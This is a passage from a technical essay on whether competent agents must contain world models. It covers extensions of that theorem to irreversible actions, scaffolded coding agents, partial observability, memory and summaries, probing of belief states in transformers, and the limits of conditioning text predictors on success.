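In practice, though, the developer's software usually performs the reset, often at the end of a task, and clears the model's context at the same time. Suppose that resetting the flaky test also wipes the agent's memory. Given a bet where "reset" is the right opening, the agent resets, returns to the ready state with the same goal and no record of having opened, and resets again, so it never runs the test. For the bet at $k=9$, the "at most" side wins 97% of the time, but such an agent can win only by taking the other side,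 with a probability of 0.028, for a regret of about 0.97. A chat model that starts every conversation without a record of earlier ones would have the same problem with a bet that spans several conversations. A container's reset restores only the container, so any code the agent has published on a public server stays there.

A website that changes over time violates stationarity, and the damage isn't limited to a blurred estimate. Let the flaky test depend on an outside website, and let an update next week lower the pass rate permanently from 0.7 to 0.5. The goals say "eventually", so the agent may wait. If it wants many passes, it runs the test ten times today. If it wants few, it keeps resetting until the update arrives. The two sides of the bet no longer share one probability:

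| $k$ | At most $k$ passes, after the update | More than $k$ passes, before the update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

An optimal agent now switches at $k=6$, and the outsider records a pass rate of 0.6. The test's actual pass rate is not 0.6 either before or after the update.

Adding the date to the state would make the process stationary again, but no state could then recur, because dates don't repeat. Regular changes are easier to handle. If the website is slow every night, the state can include the hour of the day, which repeats daily.

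### Restricting the claim to states with a way back

An obvious repair is to apply the theorem to only part of the world. This part consists of a set of states and some permitted actions for each state. The permitted actions must never lead out of the set, and they must let the agent get from any state in it to any other. Researchers in formal verification call this an end component. A container with a reset command and no network access is an example.

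Theorem 1 applies directly to the part of the process inside the set, because this restricted process is finite, stationary and communicating if the original was finite and stationary. The restriction doesn't lower the standard the agent must meet, because chance alone decides each try in the proof's bets, so a policy that left the set couldn't achieve better odds than one that stayed.

The restricted theorem no longer covers the irreversible actions that take an agent out of the set, such as sending the email or deleting the file. An agent could avoid these actions by following a list of forbidden commands, without knowing what would happen afterwards or with what probability. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether plans are safe. The restriction is a serious loss for that use, because irreversible steps matter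 most in a safety check.

Richens and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss evolution. They suggest that an animal might have to solve either-or tasks without repeated attempts, "perhaps due to risk of death", and would therefore need a world model. The intuition is reasonable, but Assumption 1 excludes environments containing a state the agent can't leave, and death is such a state.

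A small risk of an irreversible accident weakens the result less than the strict premise suggests. Suppose each run of the flaky test passes with probability 0.69, fails with probability 0.30, and wipes the disk for good with probability 0.01. The rerun action is now outside any set with a guaranteed way back, so the restricted theorem excludes it. But an optimal agent still switches at $k=7$ in the ten-run bet. To complete ten runs, it has to get through the first nine without wiping the disk, which happens with probability $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$. This lowers the best odds on both sides of the bet by nearly the same factor, and regret depends only on the ratio of those odds. With more runs, the estimate would approach 0.697, the pass rate among runs that leave the disk intact.

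So the method degrades gradually, at least in this example, but it becomes impractical for long goals. A bet on a thousand runs would require the agent to survive 999 of them, which the best possible policy would manage about once in 23,000 attempts. The regret bound would still be meaningful in theory, but nobody could check by experiment whether an agent satisfied it.

Another way to make states recur is to count similar situations as the same state. An agent can't send the same customer a first payment reminder twice, but it can send first reminders to many customers. If the state is "a customer with an unpaid invoice who has had no reminder", the agent returns to it with each new customer, and we could estimate from its bets how often reminders work on average. The estimate would describe an average customer. It also assumes that customers don't talk to each other, because if they did,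 the outcome of one reminder would affect the next.

### Which system the policy belongs to

Richens and colleagues leave open what computes a policy, which matters a good deal for scaffolded agents.

Three coding agents could face the ten-run bets on the original flaky test. The first is a network whose training included thousands of runs of this test, and it picks the right side without help. The second uses a network that has never encountered the test, but its scaffold pastes a notes file containing the line "passes 70% of the time" into every prompt. The third calls a simulator its developer wrote, simulates the ten runs a thousand times, and picks the side that wins more often. All three switch at $k=7$. The outsider's procedure uses only the agents' choices, so it returns the estimate 0.7 in each case.

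The theorem's conclusion is true for all three agents, since each system as a whole contains the pass rate. But only the agent with the trained network has the pass rate in its weights, and people who say that language models have world models are usually making a claim about the weights. A scaffolded agent's good performance isn't evidence for that claim unless one can rule out that the information came from the notes or the tools.

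We could try to settle this by defining the agent as the network alone. The notes file is then part of the environment that the network observes, and the network's policy contains a rule for turning a stated pass rate into a good bet. An experimenter can confirm this by changing the pass rate in the file to 30%. The agent with notes will then switch at $k=3$, while the agent with the trained network will still switch at 7. This test is useful, but it requires access to the inside of the system, which the theorem's procedure was supposed to make unnecessary.

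If we draw the boundary around the network alone, the call to the simulator counts as an action, and it comes before the agent has reset or rerun anything. Both sides of each bet in the proof specify the first action, so the agent loses whichever side it takes. Its regret is 1 on every bet, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If we draw the boundary around the network and simulator together, the call is part of the agent's deliberation, the first action is the correct one, and the same program satisfies the theorem's premise. The same problem arises for models that write out private reasoning before they answer. If each reasoning token is an action, the first action is a word like "Let's". The bets work only if an action is something that reaches the environment.

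Richens and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in interpretability research. When researchers find a world model with a probe, it can be unclear whether the world model was in the network, the probe, or both jointly. The procedure Richens and colleagues propose doesn't use a probe, so it avoids that ambiguity. But applying it to a scaffolded agent would not show whether the world model is in the network, the agent's files, or a tool.

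The outsider has to put every bet to the same policy, but a scaffolded agent may write a note after the first bet and answer the second differently because of it. The outsider would therefore have to restore the notes and any other memory to their original state before each question. With a commercial model, the outsider would also have to make sure that the provider hasn't replaced the network between questions.

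### The same weights on two scaffolds

How much a scaffold can change an agent's performance became clear in September 2026, from the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is the nonprofit organization behind ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's games are turn-based and come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

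| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, though they come from different effort levels. At the maximum level on both scaffolds, the gap is 36 percentage points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance. The difference between the columns is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

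The two scaffolds differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model keeps whatever notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about \$19,000 for a score of 99.9% compared with about \$26,000 for 62.7%.

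OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and replaced the sliding window with compaction. With the official scaffold, Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general finding.

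Which scaffold is fairer depends on what one wants to compare. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if the settings and costs are public. But comparing a score from one scaffold with a score from the other is clearly a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. ARC Prize now labels every ARC-AGI-3 score with the scaffold that produced it.

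The results mean that "GPT-6 Astra" refers to more than one policy in the theorem's sense. With two kinds of memory, the same weights give two different maps from histories to actions, and one is far more competent than the other. A premise about competence can therefore hold for one but not the other.

The results also suggest where the knowledge was. ARC Prize keeps the games in this test set private, although it acknowledges that some leakage is possible, and running a model doesn't change its weights. So unless the games had leaked, whatever Astra knew about a particular game's rules by the end of it must have been in the notes, the conversation or the preserved reasoning, while the weights supplied the ability to work the rules out. In the Standard harness, some of what Astra knew about the games can be read directly. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for its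 notes, which it used to record the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and plans several moves long.

A third scaffold, PRO-LONG, gave Astra a sandbox for running code, which Astra used to build its own simulators. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, others to model combat and the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize advises readers to treat the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. As in the flaky test example, the agent calls a simulator, but here the network wrote the simulator during the game.

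None of these percentages can be used as $1-\delta$. ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how few actions it needs compared with human players, but regret doesn't depend on the number of actions. The games are also deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and an agent can master them all without having to tell a 70% chance from a 50% chance.

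## When the agent does not see the whole state

A coding agent sees what its terminal prints, but not a cache it hasn't opened, the load on a remote server, or what the user really wants. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has states and actions as before, plus a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Zhu uses this as the general formulation for generalist agents.

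Hidden state breaks the original proof because a bet no longer depends on a single probability. Suppose the flaky test passes 90% of the time with a clean cache and 50% of the time with a stale one. The agent can't see the cache and has no reason to think one kind likelier than the other. The cache changes so rarely that it will stay the same for all ten runs. The odds of each side of the bet are then an average of two cases:

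| $k$ | At most $k$ passes, clean cache | At most $k$ passes, stale cache | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.828 | 0.420 |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.945 | 0.508 |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.989 | 0.627 |

An optimal agent switches at $k=7$, so the outsider records a pass rate of 0.7, the same as for the original test, although neither cache gives that pass rate. More runs make this estimate less reliable. In a thousand runs, the number of passes will be close to 500 or close to 900. For any $k$ well between those numbers, each side of the bet wins about half the time, so the agent can switch almost anywhere in that range while hardly changing its chance of winning.

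The proof also relies on a policy that always takes the action bringing it closer to the tested state. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in can't follow this rule. Cifuentes gives an example with two states that look identical, where the agent must take a different action in each to reach its target. A deterministic agent that reacts only to what it currently sees keeps repeating the same action and never arrives. An agent that acts at random gets there eventually, as would a deterministic agent that remembers what it has already tried.

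Researchers proposed three ways around the problem in 2026. Cifuentes keeps the original conclusion by stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. Nayebi replaces transition probabilities with predictions of future observations. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues ask which situations an agent's memory must distinguish.

### Goals about things the agent cannot see

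In Cifuentes's version, the agent sees only observations, but whether it has achieved a goal depends on the underlying states. He proves in Theorem 3 that an outsider can still compute the transition probabilities from the policy, with the same error bound as for agents that randomize. The environment must still be finite and communicating, and the regret must be below one half.

The proof replaces the navigating policy with one that makes its opening move and then picks every action at random. In a finite, communicating environment, an agent acting at random will return to the tested state and take the tested action there as many times as the goal requires. Each attempt succeeds with the true transition probability, so the number of successes is binomial, as it was with full observation, even though the agent never finds out which of its actions counted.

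For the cache, this means separate bets on ten runs with a stale cache and ten with a clean one. As long as the cache can change from stale to clean and from clean to stale, an optimal agent switches at $k=5$ for the stale cache and at $k=9$ for the clean one. The outsider recovers 0.5 and 0.9 instead of the misleading 0.7 from the earlier bets.

Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even if all states look the same. He explains that, for these goals, the agent only has to know one probability and work out which side is more likely to win, and it can act at random after its first move. It can also achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and if every state produced the same observation, there would be nothing for it to know. Cifuentes leaves open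 which transitions an outsider could recover from goals of that kind.

He also warns that the result may not hold if delay is penalized. Acting at random is optimal only because the agent has unlimited time. For the flaky test, with its two actions, the wait would be short. But an agent typing random strings of ten lowercase letters, at a thousand strings per second, would take about 4,500 years on average to type a particular ten-letter command. Nobody would call a language model that worked this way competent, and a goal with a deadline would require it to navigate its environment.

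I think the competence premise is the bigger obstacle for language models. The agent must do well on goals about states it never sees, so it must have learned the relevant probabilities somehow. Two worlds can produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does, and still differ in their hidden transitions. An agent could never learn from interaction alone which of them it is in. A language model may have read documentation about caches, or logs in which a developer eventually opened one, but it has much less evidence about a user's intentions. For example, only the user could say whether the agent had achieved the goal "of the next ten patches offered while the user secretly wants a quick fix, the user accepts at most six".

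### Betting on future observations

Nayebi uses only what the agent can observe. The basic unit is a fixed sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as success. Nayebi calls this a test, but "forecast question" avoids confusion with the flaky test. One such question is "If you run the test three times from ready, will at least two runs pass?" For the original flaky test, the answer is yes with probability 0.784. The predictive state after a given history consists of the probability of a yes answer to each question under consideration.

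The agent answers with a *report bit*, a yes-or-no signal that has no effect on the environment. The environment then carries out the prescribed actions, and the agent wins if its answer was right. Nayebi argues that adding the bit does not make the setup less general, because any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts. A language model could write "yes" or "no", and its scaffold would then run the commands without any further decisions from the model.

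This removes much of the trouble with conversations and networked computers. A forecast question concerns what follows one history and doesn't require repeated tries, so no state has to recur. Nayebi assumes finitely many hidden states but doesn't require that each be reachable from every other, and the proofs of Theorems 2, 3 and 5 use only the probability of a yes given the history. So it doesn't matter if the agent can't unsend an email or a user has left for good. Regret is still hard to measure, because an examiner who sees each conversation only once can count the agent's wins but doesn't know how many the best possible forecaster would have had.

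How much a wrong answer costs depends on how predictable the outcome was. If the probability of a yes is $p$, call its distance from one half the margin, $m = |p - \tfrac12|$. An agent that gives the worse answer with probability $w$ has a regret of

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, always giving the worse answer produces a regret of 0.89. At $p = 0.51$, it produces a regret of only 0.04. Nayebi's Theorem 2 turns this around. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average regret over histories and questions, and let $q_\gamma$ be the share of cases with a margin of at least $\gamma$. In those clear cases, the average probability of giving the worse answer is at most

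$$\frac{\bar\delta}{q_\gamma\,c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

If half of the cases have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret is 0.05, the agent gives the worse answer in at most 15% of the clear cases. To do this well across many different questions, it needs some mechanism for predicting the results of actions. But the questions have to be varied, because in a repository where nearly every test passes, a model that always answers yes has low regret without predicting anything. Nayebi therefore assumes that clear yeses and clear noes both occur with some minimum frequency.

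Even perfect answers don't determine the predictive state, as Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows with an environment of four hidden states. In a software version of the example, a build has already succeeded or failed, but the agent's screen still shows "pending". After the agent takes any action, the screen shows the result and never changes again. The build succeeded with probability $r$, which is greater than one half. Every forecast question then has a yes-probability of 0, $1-r$, $r$ or 1, and the best answer is yes exactly when a permanent display of "succeeded" would make yes correct. The agent gives the same answers at $r = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, so an outsider can't tell from its answers which value is true. The bets in the original proof revealed more because each run of the test was a fresh draw, whereas here every further look shows the same result.

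To recover the probabilities themselves, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on a yes and entering an independent lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries, the chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the true probability is 0.7, an optimal agent prefers the forecast question to the seven lotteries with the lowest chances and prefers the other three lotteries to the question. The outsider divides seven by ten and gets 0.7. For an agent that randomizes, the outsider averages the probabilities with which it picks the question. Theorem 3 bounds the mean squared error of these estimates for $K$ lotteries:

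$$\text{mean squared error} \;\le\; 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With $K = 10$ and an average regret of 0.01, the right-hand side is $0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225$, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15. Even infinitely many lotteries would only lower this bound to 0.14, whereas reducing the regret to 0.001 with $K = 10$ would lower it to 0.067. Because the bound applies to an average, a bound of 0.15 would allow 9% of the estimates to be wrong by as much as 0.5.

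Nayebi suggests that this method could be applied to frontier agents in open-ended settings. Language models suit the method because an experimenter can copy a conversation at any point and offer each lottery to a separate copy. The results cover only the histories and questions in the experiment. Nayebi's Theorem 4 also recovers the rule by which the predictions change after each action and observation, but it requires a finite set of core predictions that update linearly. Nayebi expects this only in restricted workflows that can be reset.

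When a user's intentions are hidden, a forecast question might be "If the agent deletes the failing test, will the user object?" A model with low regret on such questions must predict the user's reactions, but it doesn't have to represent intentions as such. If two intentions would lead to the same reactions to everything the agent might do, the predictive state doesn't distinguish them.

### Context, notes and summaries as memory

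Nayebi defines memory broadly, as any function of the history, $M = f(h)$, that retains everything in the history that the agent's answers depend on. A language model's context fits this definition, and so does a notes file or a compressed summary, provided the model has no other access to the past.

Theorem 5 concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. If the memory is also the same, the agent must answer any question with the same probabilities after both. Now take a question to which the right answer is a confident yes after one history and a confident no after the other. The agent's two probabilities of error add up to 1, so it is wrong half the time on average, however clever it is. This gives a minimum regret of

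$$\bar\delta \;\ge\; q\,\frac{c(\gamma)}{2},$$

where $q$ is the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories shares one memory and that a randomly drawn question demands opposite answers, each with a margin of at least $\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.25$, $c(\gamma)$ is two thirds. If $q = 0.3$, the regret is at least $0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \div 2 = 0.1$. Conversely, an agent with a lower regret must confuse fewer such histories.

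If the whole history fits into the context, Theorem 5 implies nothing about how the network organizes what it has read. Two different histories are two different texts, so the memory distinguishes them before the network has computed anything. The model may still answer badly, but that isn't a failure of memory in Nayebi's sense.

It does constrain software that discards text. Suppose that in one session the agent cleared the cache, and in another it restored an old, stale copy. Both sessions end in ready, and the scaffold summarizes both as "environment set up, test not yet run". If the model is then asked whether at least eight of the next ten runs will pass, the correct answer is yes in the first session, where the probability is 93%, and no in the second, where it is 5%. The model can't get both right from the same summary. The summary would need another clause recording what happened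 to the cache, because even a better network couldn't recover that from the current one.

Saved notes can fail in the same way, because the agent usually has to write them before it knows what it will need them for. But notes and summaries are plain text, so a researcher can check directly whether two histories led to the same memory. Checking this in a recurrent network or a human would require examining internal states.

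An agent can also lose information about a user when earlier text is dropped. For example, one user says early on that the failing tests document known bugs and must stay, while another says that obsolete tests should go. Hours later, both write "clean up the tests", but the summary of each conversation contains only "user cares about test quality", so the agent can't tell which user wanted the failing tests kept.

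In practice, an agent can often look again, for example by inspecting the cache or asking the user to repeat the instruction. Nayebi's questions don't allow this, because they prescribe the actions. When the environment still holds the missing information, a poor memory may only slow the agent down. But if an error message appeared once and left no log, the agent's memory may be the only record of it.

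### When different worlds demand different actions

Yamin and colleagues drop the report bit and study agents that only act. The environment has several versions, called domains. The agent sees the current state and its goal but must infer the domain from experience.

Their Theorem 1 applies to two domains that meet two conditions. First, every sufficiently good policy in either domain must pass through the same bottleneck state with probability at least $\rho$. Second, in that state and for the same goal, the two domains must have no good actions in common, and each good action must be better than every other action by at least $\Delta$. If the domains shared a good action, the agent might be able to take it without knowing which domain it is in.

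Let $\varepsilon$ be the most by which the agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible in any domain and for any goal. A discount factor $\beta$ reduces the weight of each later step, and $T$ is the latest time at which the bottleneck occurs. If

$$\varepsilon < \tfrac12\,\rho\,\beta^{T}\Delta,$$

then the agent's memory at the bottleneck must follow different probability distributions in the two domains. The distance between the distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon/(\rho\beta^T\Delta)$. With $\rho = 1$, $\beta = 0.99$, $T = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the shortfall must be below 0.226, and a shortfall of 0.05 forces a distance of at least 0.78. If the bottleneck comes after 500 steps, the shortfall must be below 0.0016. With ordinary discounting, the theorem therefore requires almost nothing of an agent's memory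 late in a long task.

A user's intention can serve as the domain. "Fix the failing test" may mean correcting the code or updating the test's expected output, and the agent must choose one when it edits a file. Asking which one the user meant is a good action under either intention, so the theorem doesn't require the agent's memory to distinguish them at that point. Once the user answers, the good actions differ, so the agent must keep the answer in its context, notes or summary until it makes the edit.

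The researchers tested their ideas in a small gridworld called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one going down, and the agent's goal is the end of one of them. In half of the conditions, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent can discover this only by trying them at the fork. The researchers trained each kind of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each. They then trained a probe to guess whether the controls were swapped:

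| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit to the fork | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Sees the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

An agent without memory succeeded every time when it was told which controls it had. One that had neither memory nor this information did worse than the 50% it could have got by guessing, because contradictory experiences at the fork kept it from settling on either arm. Memory clearly helped, but it doesn't explain all the differences. A recurrent agent that was told the domain still reached only 0.78, so the other recurrent agents' failures may have come from imperfect training rather than from not knowing the domain.

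Strictly speaking, no agent in ForkWorld can satisfy the theorem's premise. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, which takes the correct arm on the first visit. At that point nothing has revealed the domain, so no agent's memory can differ between the two domains. The theorem therefore implies that every agent's shortfall is larger than the premise allows. The differences in memory on later visits fit the idea behind the theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. A chat model with a new user is in the same position, because it can't match a model that already knows what the user wants. Nayebi avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best answer available given the history.

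Yamin and colleagues also prove that a memory can contain enough information to reconstruct the local transition probabilities, but they assume that the memory already suffices to predict how well each action would serve a set of one-step goals. This is a considerably stronger assumption than good performance. In ForkWorld, they trained a network to predict the agent's next position at the fork from the agent's memory and action. The network was wrong 17% of the time for the recurrent agent that saw only states, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the agent without memory, the network did no better than that guess.

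### Do transformers track hidden states?

The theorems do not show what a language model does when the entire history is in its context. It might compute a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. In a finite environment with known dynamics, the belief state is enough to answer every forecast question.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and looked for belief states in them. The training sequences came from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. According to Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), they found that they could compute the belief state from the network's activations with a linear formula, and that the network updated this state with every token. With three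 hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points often form an intricate pattern that researchers can look for in the activations. The same patterns occur in recurrent networks, according to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025).

Those networks were trained only on the artificial sequences. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Without any further training, they gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit.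 The fit collapsed when the researchers scrambled the pairing of belief states and activations.

To check that the models use this information, the researchers also overwrote the part of the activations associated with the belief state at the last ten positions, inserting beliefs from a different sequence. The models' predictions then matched the inserted beliefs better than the letters in their actual input. Inserting random beliefs didn't have this effect.

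This is good evidence that the models use something close to a belief state, at least for their next prediction. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model still did no better on several of them than a forecaster that looks only at the previous letter. The probes also scored surprisingly well on some sequences with only short-range patterns. A belief state can contain information that matters only for predictions several letters ahead, and the researchers say it is unresolved whether the models use that information. Answering Nayebi's longer forecast questions would require it.

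Jerpelea tested whether the finding carries over to text closer to ordinary prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while one of eight hidden influences biased its word choice. The influences were arranged in a ring, and at each token the current one had a 5% chance of changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents. A probe of its activations identified the current influence 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The probe's best $R^2$ for the belief state was 0.49, well below the values for the letter sequences.

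A comparison network was trained on documents in which the influence could jump to any of the other seven. Probing this network on the original documents still gave an $R^2$ of 0.41, so most of what the probe found is the ability to recognize the current influence from recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of which influence tends to follow which. This fits the finding that the difference disappeared in the opening stretch of each document, before the influence first changed.

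In all of these experiments, the network's predictions had no effect on the hidden state, so the belief states that researchers have found in transformers so far are about processes that the network could not influence. Agents often act on the state they need to track. For example, a coding agent can clear the cache, and a careless question can change what a user wants.

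## Predicting text and choosing actions

In the first stage of training, a language model reads text that people wrote and estimates what comes next. It can track a hidden state well without ever having to change it. An agent in the theorems' sense chooses actions because they help bring about a goal, and even a model that predicts text perfectly can be very bad at that.

In the flaky-test environment, rerunning a failed test is pointless until someone resets it. Suppose 80% of the developers in the training logs rerun it anyway. An accurate predictor continuing such a log therefore writes "rerun" 80% of the time. Resetting would be better, but training on prediction doesn't reward the model for choosing the better action.

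A predictor estimates $P(a \mid h)$, how often action $a$ follows history $h$ in text like its training data. A goal-conditioned policy also depends on a goal. The obvious way to give the predictor a goal is to write it into the text.

### Prompting for success

If someone starts the log with "this session ended with a passing test" and lets the model continue, the continuation should resemble sessions that ended well. Some researchers build agents on this idea. They train a network to predict each action from the situation and the total reward the actor went on to collect, then use it to predict the actions that accompany a high reward.

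However, the actions that accompany success aren't always the ones most likely to produce it. Suppose a release is broken and a developer has time for one attempt to repair it. In 1,000 past sessions, developers did the following:

| Action | Sessions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on an untested patch | 900 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Play safe and restore the old version | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

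Of the 140 successful sessions, 90 were gambles. A model that accurately predicts successful sessions therefore gambles 64% of the time and succeeds with probability $0.64 \times 0.1 + 0.36 \times 0.5 = 0.24$. Playing safe every time would succeed with probability 0.5, so the model's regret is 0.51, just above the limit of one half that Cifuentes sets for agents that randomize. The prompt helps, since without it the model would succeed only 14% of the time, for a regret of 0.72. The original theorem requires a deterministic agent, but if the model always takes its most likely action, it always gambles, and its regret rises to 0.8.

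Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general formula. If $\beta(a)$ is the share of past actors who took action $a$ in this situation, a predictor conditioned on success takes it with probability

$$\pi(a) = \beta(a)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid a)}{P(\text{success})}.$$

The formula, which is Bayes' rule, multiplies the gamble's share by $0.1/0.14 \approx 0.71$ and the safe option's share by $0.5/0.14 \approx 3.6$. The gamble started out nine times as common, so it is still the more common choice. More data wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

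A prompt that changes $\beta$ could help more. If the prompt makes the log appear to come from a team of experts, and such teams play safe half the time, the model plays safe 83% of the time and its regret falls to 0.13. This works only if the model has learned how experts behave in this situation.

### When conditioning on success works

In a deterministic environment, each action either works or fails, so conditioning on success rules out every action that fails, however often past actors chose it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the conditioned predictor is optimal in such an environment, provided that the prompt specifies the best achievable reward and that some of the past actors obtained it.

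They also bound the damage when the environment is nearly deterministic. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability that an action has an unexpected result, $\alpha$ the share of past sessions that reached the target reward, and $H$ the number of steps, each worth at most one unit of reward. With a suitable target, the conditioned predictor falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 3\right)H^2.$$

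For ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 13 units, which guarantees nothing because the total reward can't exceed 10. Large regret does occur in one of their examples, where a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time, but only 1% of past actors chose the good one. The good action's rarity exactly offsets its higher success rate, so the conditioned predictor chooses each action half the time, for a regret of 0.49.

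Long tasks are a problem even without randomness, because a prompt for success needs past successes to draw on. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where the number of sessions needed grows like $10^{H/2}$ with the number of steps $H$, reaching ten billion for 20 steps. They also find that conditioning generally can't join the good first half of one session to the good second half of another. For example, some logs might show developers getting a broken build to pass and others might show them deploying a passing build, with no log showing both. Planning algorithms that work one transition at a time can combine the two. A large language model might also do so by generalizing, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Theorem 1 also uses goals such as betting on at most six passes in ten runs, and few logs are likely to contain bets like that.

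*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) attributes the failure to luck. The untested patch works 10% of the time across all past sessions but every time in the successful ones, so a predictor conditioned on success imitates people whose untested patches never failed. The paper's Theorem 2.1 concerns goals that an agent can achieve every time. With unlimited data, prompting for such a goal achieves it every time if and only if knowing that past actors reached it reveals nothing about how the environment responded to their actions. No policy can win the ten-run bets every time, so failing this condition doesn't by itself imply high regret on them.

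Paster and colleagues address this by relabeling the data. A network groups past sessions by what the actor did, not by luck, and they label each session with its group's average reward. In the release example, every gamble would be labeled 0.1 and every restoration 0.5, so a model asked for 0.5 would always restore the old version. In a gambling game where the best possible average reward is 1, they found that ordinary conditioning scored −0.02 and their method scored 1.0. In the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.57 and 0.81, again out of 1. Ordinary text doesn't come with such labels, but it does include statements like "restoring the old version usually works", which a language model can learn from.

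### Learning from people who knew more

Imitation also goes wrong if the people in the training data knew something that the model doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A network that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize.

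The expert's choice of box is evidence about where the prize is, but a network imitating the expert picks at random. If the network treats its own choice as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having picked the prize, when the correct probability is one half. A coding model could make a similar mistake. Experienced developers clear the cache when they know it is stale, so in their logs the next test run usually passes. A model that clears the cache without evidence that it is stale may still predict a pass.

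Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model treats its own actions as interventions, which are evidence about their effects but not about the circumstances that led to them. It also disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw, so predictors would avoid it under the theorem's assumption of full observation. In practice, observations may reveal most of what the expert knew, which would reduce the error.

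They argue that prompting with a goal fails in general for the same reason. Whether an attempt succeeds depends partly on hidden facts, so a model conditioned on success also makes predictions as if those facts were favourable.

The expert's records also omit the checks the expert didn't need. Suppose the player may look inside a box before choosing. The expert never looks, so the imitator doesn't either, and it wins half the time. A player who looked first would win every time, so the imitator's regret is 0.5. Prompting the imitator for a win doesn't help, because every recorded game ended in a win.

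### Is next-token prediction myopic?

A model that learns to predict one token at a time only superficially resembles the myopic agents of Theorem 2, whose success at one-step goals reveals no transition probabilities. One-step predictions can reveal them. A myopic agent can do without the exact pass rate of the flaky test, but a predictor needs it to minimize its average loss. The loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. If the test passes 70% of the time, a predictor that gives a pass a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39.

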